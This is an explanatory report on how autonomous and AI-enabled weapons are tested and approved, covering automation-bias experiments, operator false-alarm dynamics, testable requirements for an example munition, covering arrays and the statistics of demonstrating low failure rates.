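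### Experiments on over-reliance

People sometimes rely too much on a machine, which researchers call automation bias, or reject its advice without good reason, which they call algorithm aversion. A person with automation bias may follow a wrong recommendation, or may fail to act because the machine raised no alarm.

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested about 9,000 adults, roughly 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants judged whether aircraft in pictures belonged to their own country's military or to an enemy's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds in which part of the aircraft was hidden and they had seven or ten seconds to answer. In most rounds they then received a suggestion and could change their answer. Participants were told that the suggestion came from either an AI algorithm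 or a human analyst, and that this adviser had been extensively tested or was still being tested. The suggestions were right or wrong at random.

Participants changed their answers in 23 per cent of the rounds in which they received a suggestion. When the suggestion came from an AI, people with the least background in AI changed their answers an estimated 20 per cent of the time. The rate rose to 25 per cent for people who knew a little more and fell to 16 per cent for those with the most background. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that people with a little knowledge are the most prone to automation bias.

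The evidence for this is weaker than the sample size suggests. Changing an answer is a mistake only if the advice is wrong, and these rates include changes after correct advice. Participants also averaged 2.65 correct answers in the five practice rounds, barely better than guessing, and people who are guessing have good reason to listen to an adviser.

Kahn and colleagues ran the same experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The paper gives two sets of figures for how often people changed their answers, 14 per cent for cadets against 23 per cent for the public, and 6.5 against 11.6 per cent. In both sets, the cadets changed their answers roughly 40 per cent less often. To measure automation bias more directly, the researchers also looked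 at the easier rounds with AI advice, in which participants could check the advice against the picture. In those rounds, the public followed wrong advice in 9 per cent of 1,592 trials. The paper concludes that the cadets were less prone to such errors, perhaps because of their training.

That is encouraging, but the cadets' greater skill at the task may explain much of the result. They got 77 per cent of the practice rounds right, against 52 per cent for the public, and people who can recognise the aircraft themselves need less advice.

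The cadets changed their answers in 8.5 per cent of rounds when they were told the adviser had been extensively tested, and in 4.6 per cent when they were not. Kahn and colleagues count this difference as a sign of well-calibrated trust. It often would be outside the laboratory, but in the experiment both kinds of adviser gave right and wrong suggestions at random, so the label did not indicate which was more reliable.

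Both experiments also probably make supervision look easier than it is, because participants formed their own judgment before they saw the machine's. The Patriot crew saw the machine's classification first and had almost no other information to judge by.

### How false alarms discourage intervention

Suppose a supervised weapon makes 10,000 engagement decisions and 10 of them are wrong. The operator stops 70 per cent of the wrong engagements, but also mistakenly stops 2 per cent of the 9,990 correct ones. That is 7 wrong engagements and about 200 correct ones, so only about one stop in 30 is justified.

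This operator is good at the job, but their experience will suggest otherwise, since there is about an even chance that their first 20 stops will all be needless. A needless stop has visible consequences, such as an enemy missile getting through or a commander demanding an explanation, while a wrong engagement that the operator lets pass may go unnoticed for days. The operator gradually learns to wait for stronger evidence, so they make fewer needless stops but also catch fewer errors. The first row of the table shows this operator, and the catch rates in the other rows are guesses at how their performance might change.

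| Correct engagements stopped | Needless stops | Errors caught | Errors missed | Needless stops per error caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 200 | 7 | 3 | about 29 |
| 0.5% | 50 | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| 0.1% | 10 | 2 | 8 | 5 |

By the last row, a much larger share of the operator's stops is justified, but the number of wrong engagements that get through has risen from three to eight. A commander who counted only needless stops would see the improvement and miss the increase in wrong engagements.

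Making the weapon more accurate lowers the share of stops that are justified. If 100 of the 10,000 decisions were wrong, the same operator would catch 70 errors and make 198 needless stops, so about one stop in four would be justified. Kahn and colleagues quote a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people make more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate system than with one whose accuracy varies. One would expect this if people rarely see a reason to intervene.

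Airport X-ray machines sometimes insert the image of a fake weapon into a real bag, so that screeners keep finding things and their employers can measure how many they miss. Armed forces could drill operators in the same way by inserting wrong engagements into simulator sessions. Designers can also make a needless stop less disruptive by letting the operator pause an engagement, look again and resume it within a few seconds. Accepting 200 needless pauses to catch seven errors may then be reasonable, but a pause could be disastrous when an incoming missile is a few seconds from the ship.

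### Targeting pace in the Iran campaign

A similar question about human approval arose in 2026 over software that recommends targets. US Central Command reportedly used one such tool, the Maven Smart System, extensively in the war against Iran. Kahn and colleagues write that Maven gave senior commanders information in minutes rather than hours or days, and that such software was a key part of how the United States attacked thousands of targets in a short time. Before that war, American units using Maven had needed 20 people to match a targeting cell that needed more than 2,000 in the 2003 Iraq war.

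Maven helps people find and choose targets, and commanders then decide what to attack, so it is not an autonomous weapon. But commanders may end up like the Patriot crew, with the power to decide but little to base the decision on except the computer's conclusion. Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reports that witnesses told Congress in September that human approval might not be enough to keep control of AI-enabled decisions.

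Kahn and colleagues think that the errors critics blame on the software are often human errors, unless commanders' procedures tell people to accept its recommendations uncritically. Early reports said that operators of Lavender, a system Israel used in Gaza, had only seconds to decide on a strike. Kahn and colleagues think these reports are probably wrong, and that the use of Lavender instead reflected the level of confidence in a target that commanders had chosen to accept. If so, giving each operator more time would not by itself have corrected a threshold that was too low.

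The number of targets struck per day does not show whether each check was hurried. If 20 people spent a 12-hour shift reviewing 1,000 targets, each target could get about 14 minutes of one person's time. With only two reviewers, each would get less than a minute and a half, not much longer than the Patriot crew had. To settle the argument, critics and defenders would need to know how long a person spent checking each target and whether they looked at anything besides the software's own output.

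### How much harm before someone can stop it

Scharre uses the term "damage potential" for the harm an autonomous system could do between the time it starts to fail and the time a person can correct it. It depends on the task, the surroundings and the length of that delay. For a weapon that attacks repeatedly, the number of wrong attacks is roughly the rate of attack multiplied by the delay. If a gun engages a new target every ten seconds and its operator takes a minute to notice a fault and stop it, the gun could attack about six wrong targets. In the extreme case, nobody can intervene and the weapon keeps attacking until it runs out of ammunition.

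On this argument, the limits on a weapon should depend on the harm it could do during the delay, even if failure seems unlikely. The example munition can make only one attack, but an operator who launches twenty at once could cause twenty wrong attacks if their shared recogniser is unsuited to the area and the enemy is jamming the link. If the operator launches one and learns what it hit before launching the next, the same fault causes only one wrong attack. But the other radars may move away in the meantime.

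Scharre prefers weapons that need a person's approval for each engagement, because that person acts as a natural fail-safe. The Patriot and Gettysburg crews decided to fire and hit friendly aircraft, so human approval does not prevent every error. But it may limit how many more errors follow, as the third Super Hornet's escape suggests.

Relying on supervision is most justified when engagements are slow and the crew has tested the stop function. With ten minutes between engagements, an operator can look at a fresh image, ask another unit what it sees, and stop the weapon if the two conflict. The Tornado inquiry supports this view, since a short delay would probably have saved the aircraft. But the test of the stop function has to cover the whole sequence, from when the weapon starts to go wrong until it stops, while the link is being jammed and the crew doesn't know when the fault will come.

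A test like that would also measure the delay on which Scharre's argument depends. If the slowest crew took 90 seconds, planners could work out how many wrong attacks the weapon might make in that time and restrict its ammunition, area or rate of fire accordingly. This works only if the weapon operates at the pace used in the test, and in war the enemy partly decides the pace. Patriot was largely automatic because a heavy missile attack would leave no time for anything slower, and its crews then used it in skies full of friendly aircraft. If a weapon's safety depends on slow engagements, its approval should set a maximum rate, preferably enforced by the weapon itself, since a crew under attack will be tempted to exceed it.

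## Turning "works correctly" into requirements that can be tested

A maximum rate of engagement is easy to test because a tester can measure it with a clock. Most of what people want from a weapon is vaguer at first. If the only requirement is that the example munition "works correctly", a tester doesn't know what to record, and almost any result could count as a pass.

To turn an aim like "works correctly" into a testable claim, the tester has to define five things. The function is one thing the weapon must do. The operating envelope is the range of places, weather, targets and enemy actions in which the weapon must do it. The measure is the quantity the tester records, and the threshold is the value that separates a pass from a failure. The test oracle is the source the tester uses to judge whether the weapon behaved correctly in a test, such as a tracking radar or a person who knows what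 is on the range.

Porter, McAnally and colleagues (2020) divide test design into similar steps in *Trustworthy Autonomy*, a study from the non-profit Institute for Defense Analyses. Testers identify what the system is for, which outcomes matter, which conditions might affect them, and which combinations of conditions to try. The researchers argue that the steps are the same for autonomous systems, but that the usual techniques for carrying them out work less well.

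Conn, Assaad and Tessier (2025), in *An Approach for Assessing Autonomous and AI-Enabled Capabilities within Weapons Systems*, also recommend working function by function, because people object to some autonomous functions, such as picking out human targets by their faces, far more than to others, such as path planning. But they warn that an error in one component can cause errors in others, so testers also need requirements for the whole flight.

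### Staying inside the area

The users want the munition to harm nobody outside its 10 km square. A suitable measure is the farthest its true position gets outside the square before it comes to rest, and the threshold is zero metres. A flight therefore fails even if the motor dies near the boundary and the munition glides out with its warhead safe. This rule is strict, but it avoids arguments afterwards about whether a flight passed.

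The oracle is the test range's tracking radar. It has to be independent of the munition's own navigation because false satellite signals would also shift the positions in the munition's log, so a tester who relied on the log would pass flights that ended in the village.

The envelope takes more work. The designers chose to start the abort 200 metres from the boundary. If the munition is flying straight at the boundary, takes half a second to respond and then turns at a 45-degree bank, it gets about 130 metres closer in still air before it starts to move away. With a tailwind of 10 metres per second it gets about 195 metres closer, and at 15 metres per second about 230. The 200-metre margin therefore leaves about five metres for navigation error in the lighter wind and is too small in the stronger one, even with perfect navigation. Engineers can find this problem with a page of arithmetic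 before anyone flies the munition. They can then enlarge the margin, or the approving authority can forbid launches in strong winds.

False satellite signals are harder to handle. To absorb a 500-metre shift as well as the lighter wind, the margin would have to be about 700 metres, which would put roughly a quarter of the square off limits. The authority could instead exclude false signals from the envelope, but an exclusion is useful only if somebody can tell on the day whether it applies. An operator can measure the wind at the launch site and get a forecast for the square, but usually can't know whether an enemy transmitter will start sending false signals ten minutes after launch. This exclusion would therefore leave the operator responsible for a risk they can't manage.

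With the larger margin, the finished requirement might be that the munition never leaves the square, as measured by the range's radar, in winds of up to 10 metres per second and with false signals that shift its position by up to 500 metres. Two testers who watched the same flight would give it the same score. They should still compare the wording with what the users asked for, since Conn and colleagues note that the requirements in a purchase negotiation may differ from those in the design.

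### Attacking only air-defence radars

Staff at a test range can set out radars, trucks and cranes, fly the munition over them and count what it attacks. Because they know what they put where, they can act as the test oracle, judging whether each attack was correct. In clear cases nobody will disagree with them, since a working enemy radar in empty desert is a valid target and a farmer's truck is not.

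The chance of a wrong acceptance during a flight depends on how many objects the munition inspects. If the two recognisers together wrongly accept one object in 10,000, a munition that inspects 20 vehicles in a desert has a 0.2 per cent chance of accepting at least one wrong object. In a port with 2,000 vehicles and cranes, the chance is about 18 per cent. A threshold per flight therefore means little unless the envelope limits the number of other objects in the square. Missed radars need a separate threshold.

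The deeper problem is determining what the system should do with each test input, known as the oracle problem. *Practical Combinatorial Testing*, a software testing guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes this as the most glaring problem in testing. Even a thousand test inputs are of little help if nobody can determine the correct response to each.

People who agree on the facts of the attack on the plywood decoy might still judge it differently, because they are answering different questions. An engineer might score it as correct, because the decoy matched the signal and shape in the specification. The commander who lost a munition would score it as a failure, in line with the Department of Defense's definition. A safety reviewer might add that it was not an unintended engagement, because the commander had meant to attack whatever looked like a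 radar in that square.

Damaged and abandoned vehicles cause similar disputes. A radar with a bent antenna may be useless today but back in service after an afternoon of repairs. A crew may have run away and left the transmitter on. Even a silent, abandoned radar truck would satisfy the attack rule if it were parked near a live transmitter. The rule requires both recognisers to indicate a radar at the same spot, but a one-degree error in the receiver's bearing shifts the indicated position by about 35 metres at a distance of 2 km, so "the same spot" has to mean within some tens of metres.

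Even if the recogniser correctly identifies a working radar, the attack may be wrong if civilians are sheltering beside it. Whether it would be lawful is a matter for legal review. None of the munition's twelve functions detects people, so the munition will attack whether or not civilians are there, and a test with mannequins on the range would only confirm this. Commanders have to deal with the risk when they choose the square and the time.

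Conn and colleagues raise related questions about a weapon that recognises people. Can it tell that someone is wounded or surrendering? Can it assess what surrounds them? Does it still work when people disguise themselves or use decoys? The question about surrender also applies to a weapon that targets radars, because the crew standing around a radar may surrender.

Whether a weapon passes a test can depend on which reviewer's answers are used to score it. Suppose two reviewers agree on the right action in 90 of 100 test scenes, and the weapon takes that action in 88 of them. In the other 10 scenes, its action matches the first reviewer's answer nine times and the second's once, so it scores 97 by the first reviewer's answers and 89 by the second's. If the threshold is 95, the weapon passes only when the first reviewer's answers are used.

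Testers can reduce the problem by having the commander and the lawyers write down the right action for each kind of scene before the trial, and by reporting the results for disputed scenes separately. Readers can then see how much the overall results depend on the disputed answers, though those answers may still be wrong.

| | Stay inside the area | Attack only air-defence radars |
|---|---|---|
| Function | Abort at the boundary | Both recognisers, the attack rule and final tracking |
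| Envelope | Winds up to 10 m/s; false signals that shift position by up to 500 m | Named radar models, terrain, light, number of other vehicles, kinds of decoy |
| Measure | Farthest true distance outside the square | Wrong attacks per flight; radars missed |
| Threshold | 0 m | One figure for each, chosen by the users |
| Oracle | The range's tracking radar | Range staff in clear cases; written rulings in disputed ones |

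### Why nobody can test every combination

An envelope for the recognisers might list ten conditions: wind, light, visibility, terrain, radar model, direction of approach, jamming, camouflage, decoys and the number of other vehicles. If each has four values, such as dawn, noon, dusk and night for light, there are 4¹⁰ or 1,048,576 combinations. Testing each combination with one 30-minute flight would take about 60 years of continuous flying. Every attack would also use up a munition, and one flight per combination could not show that failures are rare.

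Testers can instead include every combination of values for any two conditions in at least one test. Ten conditions with four values each form 45 pairs, and each pair has 16 combinations of values, for a total of 720. Each test covers 45 of these combinations, one for each pair of conditions, so a small set of tests can cover all 720.

Three conditions with two values each have eight combinations, but four tests can cover every pair of values from different conditions: day, calm and unjammed; day, windy and jammed; night, calm and jammed; night, windy and unjammed. Night and windy, for example, occur together in the fourth test. Mathematicians call such a set of tests a covering array.

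For ten conditions with four values each, *Covering and radius-covering arrays* (Colbourn, Kéri and colleagues, 2010) lists an array of 24 tests that covers every pair and shows that at least 19 are needed. NIST points out that the exact minimum is unknown in most cases, so the table gives two figures for the number of tests.

| Conditions taken together | Combinations to cover | Tests needed, at least | Tests known to suffice |
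|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 720 | 19 | 24 |
| 3 | 7,680 | 76 | 112 |
| 4 | 53,760 | 304 | 508 |
| 6 | 860,160 | 4,864 | 11,197 |
| All 10 | 1,048,576 | 1,048,576 | 1,048,576 |

Testers could add two more conditions to the list without extra flights, because Colbourn and colleagues found a 24-test array that covers every pair among twelve conditions. Covering larger groups takes many more tests. Each step up in group size, such as from pairs to triples, roughly quadruples the minimum number of tests. Testers who want the smallest set may also have to build it themselves. Grömping warns in *Covering Arrays for Practitioners* that the ready-made arrays in NIST's library are sometimes substantially larger than the best known ones.

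### What these arrays assume about faults

A tester who relies on 24 tests assumes that one or two conditions are enough to trigger any fault, and that the fault appears whenever those conditions occur together. The tester also assumes that the four values fairly represent everything between them, and that the oracle detects the failure.

For conventional software, it is reasonable to assume that failures depend on only a few conditions. In a NASA database that NIST studied, 67 per cent of the failures were each triggered by a single value. Combinations of up to two values accounted for 93 per cent, and up to three for 98 per cent. In the other applications, which included medical devices and a web browser, combinations of at most four to six values accounted for every failure. Even so, NIST estimates that testing only pairs may miss 10 to 40 per cent of faults or more, and considers it insufficient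 for critical software. Testing every combination of three values would be a better minimum for the munition's hand-written functions.

This pattern probably comes from how people write programs. A programmer may put a check for high volume inside a check for low pressure, so a mistake in the inner code causes a failure only when both conditions are true. A NIST tutorial (2019) explains that interactions matter because they affect the path through the program. Few paths depend on six conditions at once.

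A learned recogniser has no such lines. It combines thousands of details of the picture into a score, so many small influences can add up. One might give a clear view of a radar a score of 0.95 and accept anything above 0.5. Dusk, dust, a camouflage net, a steep approach and dark terrain might each lower the score by 0.1. With any four of these, the score is 0.55 and the munition still recognises the radar, but with all five it is 0.45 and the munition flies past. Only one combination in 1,024 has all five, so if the tests resemble random picks, the 24-test array has about a 2 per cent chance of including it and the 112-test array about 10 per cent.

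The four values also summarise camera images more crudely than they summarise readings from a clock or a wind gauge. "Desert" covers countless different images, and a recogniser that works over one desert may fail over another with darker rock, so a single flight labelled "desert, noon" tests very little of what the label covers.

Covering arrays are still worth using on the whole munition, since they will expose ordinary interactions, such as a radio link that interferes with the receiver. But testers would learn much more by recording the recogniser's score in each flight than by recording only hits and misses. In the example above, the score would already be down to 0.65 with three of the bad conditions present, and a tester who recorded only a pass would miss that warning.

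### Why testers want to know how the system decides

If testers can't try everything, they have to generalise from what they did try. Porter and colleagues argue that this requires a model of how the system makes decisions that is good enough to predict what it will do in a new situation. Test pilots have such a model for flight. They can fly an aircraft near the limits of its speed and altitude and infer that it is safe in between, because the same aerodynamics applies throughout. There is no equivalent model of decision-making that carries over from one system to the next.

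A pressure-activated landmine and a sentry robot that shoots enemies who come too close both attack people who approach. The landmine needs little testing, because everyone understands what sets it off and can infer that it will not distinguish a soldier from a child. For the robot, a tester would first have to find out how it identifies an enemy.

A system can also get good results by relying on the wrong cue. In another of their examples, a self-driving car learns to drive where the ground rises at the edge of the road, as it does at a kerb. The car may use the rise to find the edge and pass every test there. At a cliff there is no rise, so it drives off. The car has not changed or broken, and more tests on roads with kerbs would have increased the testers' confidence without revealing the problem.

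The same could happen with the example munition if most of its training pictures showed radars on concrete pads. If the range staff also park their radars on concrete, the munition may find all 20 because it partly recognises the concrete. A tester could check for this by putting a radar on sand and a crane on a pad, but would have no particular reason to try either without already suspecting the problem, since "parking surface" is not among the ten conditions.

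Porter and colleagues recommend that testers obtain a model of the system's decisions and check that it is correct. For hand-written software, they can read the rules. For a learned function, they can change the inputs systematically and map how the outputs respond. If a system consists of separate modules, as the munition does, they can feed artificial inputs into each module and then into progressively longer chains, to catch faults that appear only when modules interact.

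They also advise testers to look for surprises as well as failures. If the munition recognises a radar in thick dust when everyone expected it to fail, the result is welcome, but it shows the testers' model is wrong. Commanders can often plan around a weakness they can predict, for example by not launching at dusk.

In the programmes that Porter and colleagues had encountered, developers sought to protect their algorithms by refusing to tell testers how their systems made decisions or to allow instruments on them. A system can therefore remain a black box to testers even when its developers understand it. The study recommends that the Department of Defense acquire rights to the decision software and the data it produces, and that systems have built-in equipment to record that data.

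These recommendations require substantial resources. According to the 2020 paper, mapping a learned function takes a great deal of data and labour, and the Department's workforce lacked the expertise and tools for it. A partial map can also mislead, so the paper recommends that testers check the model against new cases. The right to record data seems to offer the most benefit for the effort, because even a tester with no theory of how the recogniser works could use its scores to see which conditions bring it close to failure.

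### Whether a narrow envelope is enough

Porter and colleagues write that without a model, testers must either test exhaustively or accept an unknown amount of risk. That looks too strong, because exhaustive testing becomes possible if the envelope is small enough. They also say that the less testers understand a system, the shorter the inferences they can safely make. A defender of black-box testing, which considers only inputs and outputs, can reply that short inferences are enough if the weapon will be used only in conditions almost identical to those of its tests, so nobody needs to know how it decides.

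For the example munition, the authority could limit approval to one desert, one radar model, daylight, good visibility, light winds and few other vehicles. That fixes six of the ten conditions. If each of the other four has two values, only 16 combinations remain, and testers can fly them all.

The reply succeeds for the requirement that the weapon stay inside the area, because the physics of flight is well understood, the tracking radar shows clearly whether the weapon stayed inside, and wind and navigation error are nearly the only factors that matter.

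For the recogniser, it is much weaker. The 16 combinations cover only the conditions that somebody wrote down, and that list still omits the parking surface. The enemy can also change the conditions. A radar crew that has lost two radars on concrete pads may move the next one onto sand, hang a new kind of net over it or set up a decoy that no tester has seen. And the operator can't fully confirm that the conditions hold across 100 square kilometres of enemy territory, where a convoy of lorries could arrive after launch.

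Black-box testing is therefore most convincing where the user controls the surroundings, but the munition's user has little control over them. A narrow envelope still helps because it rules out the port full of cranes, and specialists could use recent photographs of the square to check the recogniser on the actual terrain. If the developer refuses access to the recogniser's workings, the authority has good reason to keep the envelope this small. It would still have to decide how many flights each of the 16 combinations needs.

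## How many trials it takes to show that failure is rare

The number of test flights needed depends on how rare failures must be and how much risk the approving authority will accept of passing a munition that fails too often. The number can be calculated from these two choices with a short formula, and it is large even for modest standards.

### The zero-failure formula

Suppose testers want to show that the example munition makes a wrong attack in fewer than 1 in 100 flights. They choose a zero-failure test, which the munition passes only if it makes no wrong attacks in a fixed number of flights.

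Call the chance of failure on each flight p. The chance of one clean flight is 1 − p, the chance of two in a row is (1 − p)², and the chance of n in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. A munition that fails 1 time in 100 would get through 10 flights about 90 per cent of the time and 100 flights about 37 per cent of the time. Testers usually want to bring that chance down to 5 per cent or less:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≤ ln(0.05). Because ln(1 − p) is negative, dividing by it reverses the inequality:

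n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

For p = 0.01 the right-hand side is 298.07, so the testers need 299 clean flights. For 90 or 99 per cent confidence, they replace 0.05 with 0.10 or 0.01.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean trials, 90% confidence | Clean trials, 95% confidence | Clean trials, 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 230 | 299 | 459 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,302 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 23,025 | 29,956 | 46,050 |

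Ruling out a failure rate ten times lower takes about ten times as many trials, while raising confidence from 90 to 99 per cent only doubles the number.

Reliability is the chance that the munition works on any one flight, while confidence is how unlikely a bad munition is to pass by luck. As Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) explain in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, 95 per cent confidence means that a system with a failure rate above the limit would have had at most a 5 per cent chance of completing the trials without a failure. It does not mean that this munition has a 95 per cent chance of meeting the standard. That chance also depends on how reliable the munition was expected to be before testing.

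Even specialists can confuse reliability and confidence. Collins (2010), in *Binomial Distribution*, a US Army guide for statisticians, states that showing 95 per cent reliability with 90 per cent confidence takes 29 trials with no failures, or 46 with one. The correct numbers are 45 and 77, and Collins's are for 90 per cent reliability with 95 per cent confidence. A weapon that failed 5 per cent of the time would pass the 29-trial test about 23 per cent of the time, more than twice the intended 10 per cent.

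### When a good weapon fails the test

A zero-failure test can also reject good weapons. A munition that fails 1 time in 1,000, a tenth of the rate the standard allows, would still have about a 26 per cent chance of failing at least once in 299 flights. To have a 95 per cent chance of passing, a munition would need a true failure rate of about 1 in 5,800.

Testers can instead allow up to one failure in 473 flights. The munition that fails 1 time in 1,000 then passes about 92 per cent of the time. But the testers have to choose this rule before the test starts. If they plan 299 flights and extend the test to 473 only after seeing one failure, a munition that fails 1 time in 100 gets a second opportunity to pass, which raises its overall chance of passing from 5 to about 7.6 per cent.

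Programmes that can't run this many trials often settle for less confidence. STAT T&E COE (2013), a US defence centre that advises on test statistics, describes a hypothetical drone that must average at least 100 flight hours between failures. Under a common rule, testers fly it for 300 hours and allow one failure, which gives 80 per cent confidence. A drone that only just averaged 100 hours would pass about 20 per cent of the time, and one that averaged 200 hours would fail about 44 per cent of the time, so a test this short is not much use to either the buyer or the developer.

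### What the numbers mean in use and what they cost

A limit of 1 failure in 100 launches allows an average of five failures in 500. Five motor failures over empty desert may be acceptable, but five attacks on the wrong target probably are not, so the users need to set a separate limit for each kind of failure. After a test with no failures, the true rate may be far below the limit, but the test alone gives little reason to assume so.

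The 299 flights also cover only one set of conditions. If the users need separate assurance for eight environments, such as desert, port, forest and snow, they need 8 × 299 = 2,392 flights. Testing each of the 16 combinations in the narrow desert envelope separately would take 4,784. Spreading 299 flights over eight environments leaves about 37 in each, and 37 flights without a failure rule out only a failure rate above about 8 per cent in that environment.

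If each live trial costs $100,000, including the munition, then 299 trials cost about $30 million, 2,995 cost about $300 million, and 29,956 cost about $3 billion. For a missile that costs $1 million to fire, even 299 trials would cost about $300 million.

Real programmes conduct far fewer than 299 firings. The AARGM's longer-range successor has had about one publicly known firing a year, and at that pace 299 would take roughly three centuries. Its five known firings, even if all succeeded, would rule out only failure rates above 45 per cent. Major American weapon programmes now take more than 12 years on average to deliver a capability, according to GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026), an audit for Congress. Fitting 299 firings into 12 years would require one every two weeks.

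Testers could run some trials without destroying a munition. They could hang the camera and radio receiver under a crewed aircraft and fly them past radars and cranes hundreds of times for the price of fuel and range time. They would learn a lot about the recognisers but almost nothing about the dive, the warhead or the abort.

### Three assumptions behind the formula

The formula is valid only if the trials are independent, if they resemble real use, and if the system stays the same throughout.

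Trials are independent if the result of one doesn't change the chances in the next. Suppose testers fly the munition 30 times at each of ten sites, and at any one site it either always works or always fails. The 300 flights then contain only ten independent results, and ten successes rule out only a failure rate above 26 per cent. Learned recognisers are especially prone to repeating results in this way, because the same picture gives the same answer every time.

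Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, list other reasons for linked results. One failure may corrupt the software's memory and cause the next, or conditions may get steadily worse, as when an aircraft flies into a storm. They also show that when an assessor doubts that trials are independent, a long run without failures can lower confidence in the system. In their example, an assessor starts out 75 per cent sure that a safety system fails at most once in 100,000 uses, and wants to be confident that it fails less than once in 10,000. Clean trials raise the assessor's confidence at first. But after enough of them, even a good system should have failed once or twice, so it becomes more likely that the tests are all too easy or that the test oracle is missing failures. From then on, each clean trial lowers the assessor's confidence.

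A few isolated failures can then be more reassuring than none, because they show that the tests can produce a failure and that somebody notices it. Testers can get some of this reassurance by deliberately flying a munition with a known fault and checking that the range staff record the failure.

Trials must also resemble real use, with each kind of situation coming up about as often as it will in war. Suppose the munition never fails in the desert but makes a wrong attack on one flight in five over ports. It would pass any number of desert trials, but if a tenth of its launches were over ports, its overall failure rate would be 2 per cent, twice the limit. The covering arrays that testers use to find faults do not meet this condition, because they give rare and common combinations similar weight. Even if the munition passes every test in a covering array, those tests cannot be counted as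 trials in the formula.

The enemy can also change these proportions. If decoys appear in 1 test flight in 50 and the enemy then buys thousands of them, the failure rate measured in those tests no longer applies.

Finally, the trials must all test the same system. If the developer changes the recogniser after 200 flights without a failure and the munition then completes another 99 without one, only the 99 are direct evidence about the new version, and they rule out only a failure rate above about 3 per cent. A small correction probably leaves most of the earlier evidence relevant, but the formula gives no way to decide how much.

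### Why testing alone cannot show very high reliability

In the early 1990s, two papers argued that testing could not establish the reliability demanded of the most critical software. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered systems such as flight controls, which may be required to fail less than once in a billion 10-hour missions. Such a system would average about 10 billion hours between failures, so testers running one copy would wait an average of about 1.14 million years to see a single failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, they would still wait about 114 years.

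One way to try to get around the problem is to fix each bug as it appears and extrapolate from the improvement. In one experimental program, the failure rate fell from 98 per cent of inputs to less than 0.1 per cent over six bugs. On that trend, engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years, because each remaining bug is rarer than the one before and takes longer to find.

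The other way is to build several versions of a program and have them vote. If two versions each fail once in a million runs, and their failures are independent, they will fail together only once in a trillion. But Butler and Finelli point out that nobody can confirm the failures are independent without observing how often the versions fail together, which takes as much testing as showing directly that failure is rare. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 versions of one program failed on the same inputs much more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

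The example munition attacks only when its radio and camera recognisers agree, so testers need to measure how often both are wrong about the same object. Testing each recogniser separately would be the same shortcut. If each wrongly accepted 1 object in 100, and their errors were independent, together they would wrongly accept 1 in 10,000. Testers could then support that rate with 299 clean trials on each recogniser, 598 in all, instead of 29,956. But some objects can fool both recognisers. An airport's weather radar looks like a radar and transmits like one, and so does a good decoy.

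The other paper, *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993), reaches a similar conclusion by calculating the chance that a system that has never failed will keep working. For an observer with no other information, a system that has run for t₀ hours without failure has a t₀ / (t₀ + t) chance of running for another t hours without failure. After 1,000 failure-free hours, it has an even chance of another 1,000. Applied to flights instead of hours, the rule gives a munition with 299 failure-free flights only about a 37 per cent chance of getting through the next 500 launches without a failure.

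Strong prior beliefs help less than one might hope. Littlewood and Strigini consider an observer who can test a system for only 1,000 hours but wants to conclude that it has an even chance of lasting a million. In one of their examples, the observer must already give it a 46 per cent chance before the test, so 1,000 hours without failure add only four percentage points. A good record with earlier products is also only modest evidence. If a development method has produced ten successes out of ten, an observer with no other knowledge should give the next product an 11/12 chance of success, or about 92 per cent.

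How much this matters for a weapon depends on how often it makes decisions. A munition that flies once may need a wrong-attack rate no higher than 1 in 1,000, which is expensive but possible to show. An air-defence system that tracks every passing aircraft needs a much lower rate per observation. To rule out an error rate like Patriot's in 2003, perhaps one in a million, testers would need roughly three million independent observations without an error.

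Littlewood and Strigini reviewed the argument about 20 years later in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011) and found that it still held. They complained that other writers had credited them with a fixed numerical limit on what testing could show, when they had meant that the limit depends on the system, the evidence and the budget.

### Starting from prior evidence

The formula leaves out anything known about the munition before its first flight. By then, engineers have reviewed its design, tested its parts and perhaps built similar weapons. Bayesian methods let an assessor include this knowledge. The assessor first assigns a probability to each possible failure rate. Together these probabilities are called the prior. The assessor then updates the prior with the test results to get the probability that the failure rate is below the limit. Most people mistake the confidence level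 for this probability.

For the example munition, suppose the assessor chooses a prior that gives the earlier evidence the same weight as 200 clean flights. Then 99 more clean flights bring the total to the 299 needed for a 95 per cent probability that the failure rate is below 1 in 100. If the earlier evidence counts as only 50 flights, the munition needs 249 more. If the assessor starts by treating every failure rate from 0 to 100 per cent as equally likely, the munition needs 298, one fewer than 299.

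A complete prior contains more beliefs than most assessors can defend. The standard curve behind the 200-flight prior, a beta distribution, implies that the assessor is already 87 per cent sure that the failure rate is below 1 in 100, and 18 per cent sure that it is below 1 in 1,000. An assessor may have good evidence for only one of these figures. When the trials produce no failures, the result can depend heavily on such details of the prior.

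Zhao and colleagues use conservative Bayesian inference to avoid this. The assessor states only what they can justify, for example that they are 50 per cent sure the munition meets its design goal of at most 1 failure in 1,000. Of all the priors consistent with that statement, the assessor then uses the one that gives the least favourable result. For a test with no failures, that prior puts 50 per cent of the belief at exactly 1 in 1,000 and the other 50 per cent just above the limit of 1 in 100.

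A munition that fails 1 time in 1,000 has a 72.2 per cent chance of making 326 clean flights in a row, and one that fails 1 time in 100 has a 3.8 per cent chance. Since the assessor began by considering the two rates equally likely, the probability that the munition meets the limit after such a run is 72.2 / (72.2 + 3.8), or 95 per cent. To reach 95 per cent, an assessor who began 90 per cent sure of the design goal would need 83 clean flights, and one who began 10 per cent sure would need 569. An assessor who could defend only the 18 per cent figure from the curve above would need 492, compared with 99 for someone who accepted the whole curve.

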